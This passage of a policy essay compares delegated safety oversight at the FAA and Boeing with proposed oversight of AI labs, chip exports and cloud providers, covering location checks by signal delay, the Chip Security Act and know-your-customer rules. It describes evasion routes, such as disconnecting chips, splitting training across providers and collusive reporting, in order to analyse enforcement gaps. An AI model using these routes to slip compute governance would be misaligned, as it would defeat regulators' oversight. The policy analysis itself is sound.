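In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the delegates a large manufacturer chooses, and it can fine a company whose managers interfere with their work. The company may not stop delegates from talking to the FAA. Manufacturers must disclose important information about safety-critical systems, including later changes. Before the FAA delegates work on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond. If these rules had existed in 2016, Boeing would have had to report the MCAS redesign, and the FAA would have had a reason to ask about the test pilot's 10-second response.

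The law also barred the FAA from certifying, after December 2022, any airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had earlier persuaded the FAA that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. This is a clearer case of politicians easing an approval than anything in the original certification. The FAA certified one of these versions, the 737-10, in 2026. Boeing (2026) says it has an enhanced system for measuring the aircraft's angle to the air.

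In February 2024 an expert panel required by the 2020 law published its review of Boeing's safety culture. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the delegates' management had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and layoff rankings. The FAA's approval of a delegate's appointment does not solve this problem, because Boeing still pays the delegate.

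Boeing had another safety failure on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Everyone survived. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and reinstalled it without four bolts that should have held it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal.

The door plug came off because of poor factory work, and the 2020 law dealt mainly with design approval, so the accident is weak evidence that the law had failed. The accident fits much better with a warning from June 2018, when Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the same factory, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were bypassing established procedures. He recommended a temporary halt to production. Pierson later testified that when they met, the programme head told him that the military,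 where Pierson had served, "is not a profit-making organization".

The FAA responded to the door-plug failure by limiting MAX production to 38 planes a month. This is a middle level of the enforcement pyramid, much more costly to Boeing than a small fine but much less drastic than closing the factory. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA has since raised the limit in steps, to 47 a month by summer 2026. Boeing wants to reach 52 in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

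The FAA had also taken back the final check on finished planes. It began issuing every airworthiness certificate for the MAX itself in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA found that its results and Boeing's were similar, and in July 2026 it announced that Boeing could again certify all its MAX and 787 planes from the following week. Government inspectors remain in the factories, where the FAA says they can now look for defects earlier in production.

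Taking turns was a sensible way to test the delegates, and the FAA could have done something similar years earlier. But the test was limited because Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing results, which gave them a strong reason to be careful. They were also checking planes against a design the FAA had already approved, which is easier than judging whether a new design is safe.

The FAA still makes some production decisions itself. In late November, Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that Boeing had opened another 737 assembly line but had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from there or speed up production.

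### What an AI regulator would have to check itself

AI labs test their own models for dangerous abilities before release. A regulator with few engineers may be tempted to accept the results, much as the FAA accepted Boeing's. It should first be able to decide for itself whether a model is new enough to need full testing. Boeing reduced scrutiny of MCAS by describing it as part of an older system, and a lab could do the same by calling a far more capable model a minor update.

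The regulator would also have to confirm that the model on sale is the one the lab tested. Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, after doing much of its safety analysis. A lab can change a model's behaviour long after the safety tests by training it further or giving it new tools. The regulator would need to hear about such changes and decide which tests to repeat.

An AI regulator would need enough skilled staff, computing power and access to the model to run some of the lab's tests itself. It could start by adapting the FAA's system of alternating weeks. The regulator and the lab could each test the same models separately, and the regulator could delegate the routine tests once the results had agreed for some time. It should still repeat a few without warning. Comparing results would be harder than for aircraft, because a finished plane can be checked against an approved design, while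 experts still disagree about what a safe AI model looks like. If the regulator cannot run a test itself, it has no independent way to judge the lab's result and should not yet delegate that test.

The lab's testers should be required to report serious concerns directly to the regulator, with protection similar to pilots'. Boeing's delegates had asked about repeated activation and false sensor readings more than two years before the first crash, but the people who could have refused the certificate never heard their questions.

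## Chip makers and the checking of where exported chips go

AI chips are much easier to check than AI models because inspectors can count them. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips, which sit in racks that an inspector can visit. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, and an inspector with the sales records of a few firms could work out roughly how much computing power each country has bought.

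US law already requires companies to get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, before sending the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, notes that applicants cannot presume BIS will approve. The controls also apply when someone moves a chip from one foreign country to another. A chip maker that wants to sell in a restricted market therefore has to satisfy BIS, whereas the OPCW can only invite AI companies to cooperate.

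### How restricted chips reach China

BIS can examine a buyer before the sale, but smugglers move the chips afterwards. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains the usual method. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre.

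Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled into China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign document for tighter rules, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion there in 2024. The *Financial Times* traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China over three months, according to Transformer, and the *New York Times* found vendors in Shenzhen openly selling Nvidia's H100, a chip they were not supposed to have.

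Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a claim that was already hard to defend and has since become harder. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that prosecutors are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. By late November the Commerce Department had put restrictions on seven Asian firms, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026).

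BIS has too few people to trace many exported chips. The CBO estimates that the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on exported chips, would require ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Most would work at desks, writing rules, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports for Congress. In April 2026 a House committee approved a separate bill to station more export control officers abroad (US House of Representatives, 2026). Even with those officers, BIS would depend on companies for most of the checking.

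### Timing a reply from a chip

Location verification is a technical check of where an exported chip is. The most popular method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message.

Suppose a distributor has told BIS that a chip is in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A trusted server at a known address in the city sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it and returns the signed number. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, a smuggler cannot replay an old answer.

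No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to cover the distance twice, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres is at most

d = 300 × t / 2

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Light travels about a third more slowly in ordinary optical fibre, so the limit is about 1,000 kilometres if the signal travels by fibre all the way. The chip is probably much closer than that, because cable detours, network equipment and signing on the chip all add delays.

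| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be, by any route | Farthest through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 17 milliseconds | 2,550 km | 1,700 km |
| 25 milliseconds | 3,750 km | 2,500 km |

Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur would take about 17 milliseconds to reach a chip in Shenzhen and return at the speed of light, and about 25 through fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is not in Shenzhen. The same reply time to a server in Hanoi would prove very little about whether the chip is in China, because the Chinese border is less than 150 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

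The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A signal travels that distance and back through fibre in 0.8 milliseconds, so the server has to be close to the data centre. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) claims only that the method can identify the country. That is more realistic for most places, and knowing the country would be enough to catch many of the chips that leave Malaysia.

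A smuggler can delay a chip's replies to make it look farther away but, as Dorsey points out, cannot speed them up to make it look closer. Stealing the chip's secret key and having a computer in Malaysia answer in its place would be more useful, so the method depends on how well the chip protects that key. The easiest trick is to disconnect the chip. The server then gets no reply, which might mean that the chip is in China, has broken, or is in a data centre that the owner keeps entirely offline for security.

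A prompt reply also doesn't show what the chip is doing or for whom. A Chinese company could rent processing power from the data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the chip would still pass the location check. The cloud provider that rents out the processing power would have to catch this, and a treaty on how companies train AI models would need other kinds of monitoring.

The method seems affordable. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers think the change to Nvidia's firmware, the basic software built into a chip, might cost less than $1 million. They estimate that the world would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. If the estimate for 2024 is roughly right, a smuggled chip is worth $36,000 to $50,000, so the servers would cost at most as much each year as about 350 smuggled chips. Engineers have already demonstrated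 the method on Nvidia's H100 using ordinary Google cloud servers, though checking every exported chip in the world would be much harder.

### The January 2026 export rule

While Congress was debating how to stop smuggling, the government made some sales to China legal. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences to sell China chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200. It now decides case by case.

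The rule requires the seller to certify that American customers have enough chips and that the exports will not take up factory capacity needed to supply them. The seller's shipments to China may not exceed half the volume it sells in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and may not use the chips for military purposes.

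The laboratory test is the strongest of these conditions because a third party carries it out. It can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows. Most of the other conditions rely on statements from the seller and the buyer, who both want the sale to go ahead, and none of them would show BIS where the chip was six months later.

The new policy also weakened the political case for tracking chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the American government cares about restricting China's access. Legal sales probably reduce demand for smuggled H200s, but smugglers still have good reason to smuggle Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are far better than anything China makes. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government was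 still allowing H200 sales case by case in early December.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, a week after a similar bill in the Senate. One of them, the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster, is a physicist who used to design chips (Nellis, Reuters). In June 2026 the bill's lead sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill.

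*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips exported for use in data centres. The mechanism could be a location check based on signal delay, a periodic audit at the customer's site, or a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for. The statement would come from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips or from another company the department considers reliable. The department could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

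The department could also keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips. A company that broke the rules would face the same penalties as for other export violations. TSMC would be exempt from the chip security requirements for chips it manufactures but does not design, and the rules would not apply to chips in the United States.

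The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, claims that it explicitly forbids kill switches, features that would let someone disable a chip remotely. The June wording is weaker. Under it, nothing in the bill may be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, a feature that stops the chip outside a permitted area, or a physical change to the chip for location checks. The bill would therefore neither require nor ban these features. The lack of a ban could matter to a customer worried about American control over its chips.

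The choice of methods creates another weakness. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that audits need only be "periodic", so a dishonest customer might know when one is coming and return the chips in time. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Nuclear inspectors insisted on entering centrifuge halls within two hours of a request for much the same reason. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring surprise audits in its rules.

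The June version of the bill also allows a year for implementation, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. It limits the initial requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect. If the department later wants stronger methods, it has up to two years after enactment to assess them and up to another two to require them. If the law passed in December 2026, stronger checks might not begin until late 2030. Rehman suspects that the industry lobbied for the extra time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes Huizenga as saying that the bill had benefited from industry feedback, but he did not say which parts.

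### The industry's objections

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups wrote to the House committee that handled the bill. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of whether the technology was feasible before Congress required it. They also pointed out that many data centres have no outside network connection. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

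Nvidia seems to have been more optimistic in private. Foster said in November 2026 that its representatives had told him during technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions from *MIT Technology Review*, which broke the story. Foster sponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral source, but his account is consistent with the H100 demonstration and with a remark the Center for AI Safety Action Fund attributes to Nvidia, that location software is "technically feasible to develop".

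The industry could still be right that a worldwide system would have unexpected problems. Finding out would take a large trial, but the trade groups want proof at global scale before any requirement, and without a requirement such proof would be very hard to get. The argument about offline data centres is weaker, because the bill would let those centres use audits or company statements instead.

A better objection is that location checks could make foreign customers distrust American chips. Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia in 2025 about the security of its chips, and in Transformer's view the bill had contributed to their concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors (hidden means of access), and argued that both were bad ideas. Checking location by signal delay requires neither, but a customer in Riyadh or Jakarta may not care about that distinction if an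 American company can locate the chips and an American agency can demand the information. Some customers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

For now, customers who switched to Huawei would have to accept much worse chips, and Huawei cannot make enough of them, so Nvidia's immediate loss would probably be small. The loss could grow as Chinese chips improve. The June version allows for this by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions are met. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. The waiver is a sensible protection against losing the market, but it also gives the industry another decision to lobby over.

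### An optional tool or a legal duty

Nvidia already has some of the necessary software. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

Customers choose whether to use Nvidia's location monitoring, so it is a poor way to catch smugglers. Suppose a company has exported 100,000 chips, and smugglers have taken 1,000 of them to China and disconnected them. If honest owners use the tool on half of the remaining 99,000 chips, the other 49,500 do not report their location either. Only about 2 percent of the 50,500 chips not reporting would be in China, and nobody would investigate them all.

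If the law required every chip to report, and faults kept 1 percent of honest owners' chips from doing so, only 990 of their chips would be silent. About half of all silent chips would then be smuggled. An investigator would have good reason to ask where a silent chip was, and the owner would be legally required to answer. A voluntary tool could still be useful as a trial, because engineers would learn how often honest owners' chips fail to report.

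A legal duty would work less well if companies could decide which failures to report. Under the 2025 bill, companies would receive the location data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents as an advantage. This protects customers' privacy, but it resembles the arrangement at Boeing, where delegates knew about a dangerous simulator result and had no duty to tell the FAA. The June version would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. The department should use that power. Companies would then report missed replies without interpreting them, and BIS would judge what they meant.

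### Nvidia's interests

BIS would find it hard to build a reliable signal-delay check for Nvidia's chips without the company's help, because Nvidia designed the chips' secret key and firmware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documents show the key needed for this check is already in its processors.

Nvidia, however, has usually been paid before a smuggler moves the chip. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Nvidia has less reason to ignore smuggling when chips are scarce, because it could sell the same chip to an honest customer, and it also has its reputation to consider. But it gains little from catching smugglers and might lose foreign customers by trying, so it is unlikely to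 build a strong check unless the law requires one or the company gets something in return.

The findings in US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) offer chip makers an incentive by suggesting that better security could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Export sales also gave American chemical companies a reason to support the chemical weapons treaty. The offer is worth less to Nvidia because the company has also succeeded by lobbying. In 2025 it led a campaign, with White House support, that kept the Gain AI Act, another export bill, out of the annual defence package.

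The Chip Security Act has got further, with the House Foreign Affairs Committee approving it on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but CongressDocket, which reproduces congressional records, lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In November lawmakers were still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures in the final defence bill.

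Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that support grew that month after news that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. The affair does not affect whether location checks work, but it made Nvidia's objections easier to ignore. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures.

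The final text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the Chip Security Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that businesses would have to track their chips, though the details may differ from the June version. The House had not voted on the final text as of 9 December. If the Act becomes law with its June provisions intact, the Commerce Department will have to consult the chip companies before choosing which checks to require of them.

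## Cloud providers as record keepers and checkpoints

A company that rents out chips knows far more about who is using them than a location check can reveal. It signs the contract, meters usage, bills the customer and can cut off access. Few companies own enough chips to train a leading AI model for someone else, so a regulator could monitor many AI developers through a handful of firms.

A know-your-customer check requires a seller to find out who its customer is and what the purchase is for. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such checks on companies that rent very large amounts of compute. A longer paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), gives cloud providers four jobs.

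### The four jobs

Cloud providers' first job would be to secure model weights and training data against theft, which they already have commercial reasons to do. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers.

The second is record keeping. Providers already store names, payment details, login locations, the hardware each customer ordered and the hours it ran. They would keep these records available for a regulator to request, for example to find out who trained a model after an accident.

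As verifiers, providers would compare what a customer says it is doing with its metered usage. As enforcers, they would refuse, slow or shut off service to a customer who breaks the rules. These two jobs are harder to ask of providers than the other two, because they require a company to act against a paying customer.

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without reading its code or data. In 2024, a large training run was recognisable because tens of thousands of chips worked at a steady rate for weeks and exchanged data with each other in regular bursts, with little traffic to the internet. The six commercial providers that Heim and colleagues interviewed often already collected this kind of information to keep their machines running well. A customer can disguise the pattern, but usually only by wasting expensive computing time.

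The pattern is probably less clear now that AI labs do much more of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores. On a provider's meters, generating those answers looks a lot like serving ordinary users. Heim and colleagues expected such changes and wanted providers to keep updating their methods.

Providers cannot see which data a customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area that could let a customer prove such a fact without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this method in commercial use.

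### The law on renting chips

For years, American export law hardly applied to cloud computing. BIS, the export control agency, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they could not buy.

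In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* made the first serious attempt to require providers to check their customers. The proposal would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any deal that could lead to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* points out that awareness of a high probability counted as knowledge, so a provider could not escape its obligations by deliberately staying ignorant. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the government could also have banned particular customers or whole countries from American clouds, or set conditions on their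 use.

The comment period for the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024 (Akin Gump, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2024). In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version seems to have followed.

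In January 2026 the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled chips. In June two members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help a provider that wants to report misuse but fears breaking a promise to its customer, though it would not affect a provider that prefers to keep the revenue.

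The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, amid suspicions that Megaspeed, the Singapore company already under investigation over its Nvidia chips, had sold Chinese firms remote access to them (McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to an overseas data centre to have a licence if they know that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company registered elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

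The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after it has received the chips. Operators already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

This closes much of the gap, but only for chips located abroad. The rule does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because those chips were never exported. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the provider to identify the company.

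In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers to report very large models, but cloud providers have no matching duty to report large training runs. Chinese law requires network operators to check users' real identities for many online services, but no public Chinese rule seems to require a report when a customer's training passes a set amount of compute. Chinese companies must also help state intelligence services when told to, so foreign customers have reason to worry about what a Chinese provider records.

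### Checking one customer

Halden Analytics, an invented company registered in Singapore, asks a data centre operator in Malaysia for 8,000 H100 chips for 60 days. The operator already has the chips.

To establish its identity, Halden first supplies its registration papers, tax number, bank details and the names of the people who will log in. Customers can fake much of this, and Heim and colleagues mention websites that claim to generate convincing pictures of identity cards with AI. But at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, the order is worth about $23 million, so the operator can afford to send someone to Halden's office.

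Next it asks who owns Halden. The shares belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a company headquartered in Shenzhen. An operator that checked only the Singapore papers would have missed this. Banks sometimes commission an intelligence report on a risky customer's owners, and Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers may need to do the same.

Ownership checks can conflict with other laws. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) examined a separate BIS rule, suspended at the time, on companies owned by blacklisted firms. It warned that European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions might bar companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS would require. It also found no commercial screening tool that could add up ownership stakes across blacklists.

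The third step is to compare the order with the legal threshold. BIS measures chips in units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A data centre needs a licence when it gives companies like Halden access to more than 12 million units, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 units per chip. At that rate, the limit is about 760 chips. Halden's order comes to 126 million units, more than ten times the limit.

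The operator must now either report the order to BIS by applying for a licence, and refuse access until the agency decides, or turn Halden away. If it turns Halden away, BIS might never hear about the attempt, and Halden could try another data centre. American banks have to report suspicious transactions even when the customer only attempted them, and a similar duty for data centres would make it harder for customers to try one provider after another.

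Halden could also claim an exemption. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. If Halden says it is building one, the operator has to decide whether to believe it, and may have only its own meter readings as evidence.

### From chips to training operations

The American limit measures how much hardware a customer can use at once. Other laws count the total number of calculations that go into training a model. A provider can estimate this from its billing records:

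total operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the customer actually achieves. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, and 60 days is 5.18 million seconds. With 34 percent utilisation, Halden's total is

8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5.18 × 10⁶ × 0.34 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Halden would pass that threshold on day 43 and would have to report the model if it planned to offer it in Europe.

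| Customer | Chips | Days | Training operations | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the American hardware limit | 760 | 60 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.13 times |
| Halden | 8,000 | 60 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 times |
| A very large run | 60,000 | 90 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 16 times |

The last row uses the chips, days and utilisation that Heim and colleagues give for a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A run with those figures would actually use about 60 percent more operations than the threshold.

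The operator in Malaysia could do this calculation as easily as Halden, but the EU does not ask it to. If it did, the operator would also need to know how Halden divided its computing time among models. Billing records set only an upper limit on the size of a model's training run, because the same bill could pay for one model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations or two models trained with half as much each, neither of which would reach the threshold. To tell one big run from two small ones, the operator would have to look at which chips were exchanging data.

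### What banks' reports catch and cost

Banks are the obvious precedent. Since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and they must now also report activity they find suspicious. They check who their customers are and, when a customer is a company, who owns it. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets international standards for these checks, and Heim and colleagues would like a similar body for compute.

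Under this system, American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2023 financial year. The Bank Policy Institute (2018), which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness*. These institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Investigators followed up on 4 percent of the median bank's reports.

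The banks had an interest in making the rules look wasteful, and the 4 percent doesn't count investigators who search the reports without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office (2020), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, estimated that 72 percent of staff at the law enforcement agencies it surveyed had used such reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. At the 11 banks it examined, compliance costs ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 percent of operating expenses. So the reports are useful to the police and banks can afford them, but they stop little of the money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized less than 1 percent of the criminal proceeds that pass through the financial system.

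Some of the excess reporting is defensive. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models a bank that is fined for failing to report a money launderer but not for reporting an honest customer. If the fine is high enough, the bank reports almost everyone, and the government can no longer tell which customers the bank actually suspects. Takáts recommends smaller fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

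Cloud providers could also end up sending regulators mostly false alarms. Researchers have trained software to tell different kinds of AI job apart with 95 percent accuracy, though mostly on jobs they had run themselves. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 large jobs a year, 20 of them training runs it must report, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of jobs of either kind. The software would flag 19 of the 20 training runs along with about 500 other jobs, and a provider worried about missing one would report them all to the regulator.

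A fixed threshold avoids most of this. Very few customers rent 8,000 chips, and the provider can count chips without guessing at anyone's motives. A regulator could require a report on every customer above the threshold and look into each one itself. Suspicion-based reports would still be useful for customers who seem to be hiding who owns them or splitting their orders, but these reports should be few enough for someone to read.

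Banks also fail in the opposite direction, by monitoring too little. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. For six years its automated monitoring had missed 92 percent of its transaction volume, partly because managers had held down spending on compliance. A company that earns money from its customers can also save money by not monitoring them, which is why examiners inspect banks and why someone would have to inspect cloud providers too.

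### Privacy and split orders

Customers may not want a provider to pass their records to a government. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would cover only a few large companies, whereas laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. This is a good answer if the threshold is thousands of chips, but it would not have worked for the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer, however small.

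It also leaves out trade secrets. A competitor that knows how many chips a lab has rented, and for how long, can estimate the size of the lab's next model. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out chips and develop their own models, so they already hold this information about some of their rivals. A reporting scheme should therefore bar the staff who handle the reports from sharing them with colleagues who build models.

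Foreign customers have a further reason for caution, because in 2022 the American government used surveillance orders to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of the customer's country, if that country is an ally, and that the two governments could then share some of the information.

A customer can also try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work among several providers, as criminals split cash deposits to stay under $10,000. Heim and colleagues argue that this is impractical at the frontier. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a lab would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. But the argument depends on where the threshold is, and Halden, at 1.4 times the EU's limit, would need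 only two providers.

The November rule deals with part of this by counting data centres together if their networks let them work as one. A company that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators might still stay below the limit at every one of them. It could then train a model by moving the partly trained weights from one operator to the next. This would be slow, but no single operator would have any reason to be suspicious. To catch it, providers would have to compare customer lists, which competition law may restrict, or report smaller orders to a regulator that could add them up.

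### Providers with a stake in the labs

The scheme is weakest where the provider and the customer have the same interests. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so no outside provider can notice anything. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such internal use, and suggest protecting whistleblowers or having the regulator inspect directly.

Other labs rent from companies that own part of them. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, according to court filings reported in 2025, and in November of that year Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Later funding rounds may have changed these shares, but all three of the biggest American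 cloud providers have invested in a lab they would be expected to watch.

If Microsoft cut off OpenAI in the middle of a training run, it would lose revenue and reduce the value of its own stake in OpenAI. Boeing's delegates had a similar conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues warn that ties between cloud providers and AI companies can create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They propose extra outside scrutiny, operating licences for providers, and antitrust action against the closest partnerships.

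A provider with a stake in a lab can still be a useful record keeper, because a regulator can compare the provider's records with those of other companies. Nvidia knows how many chips it delivered, and the electricity supplier knows how much power the data center uses. At full load, 60,000 H100s draw about 42 megawatts before cooling, so a provider that left a run of that size out of its reports would have trouble explaining its power use. These records would not show what the chips were computing, so the regulator should not let Microsoft decide whether OpenAI has broken a rule.

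## AI labs and the public institutes that test their models

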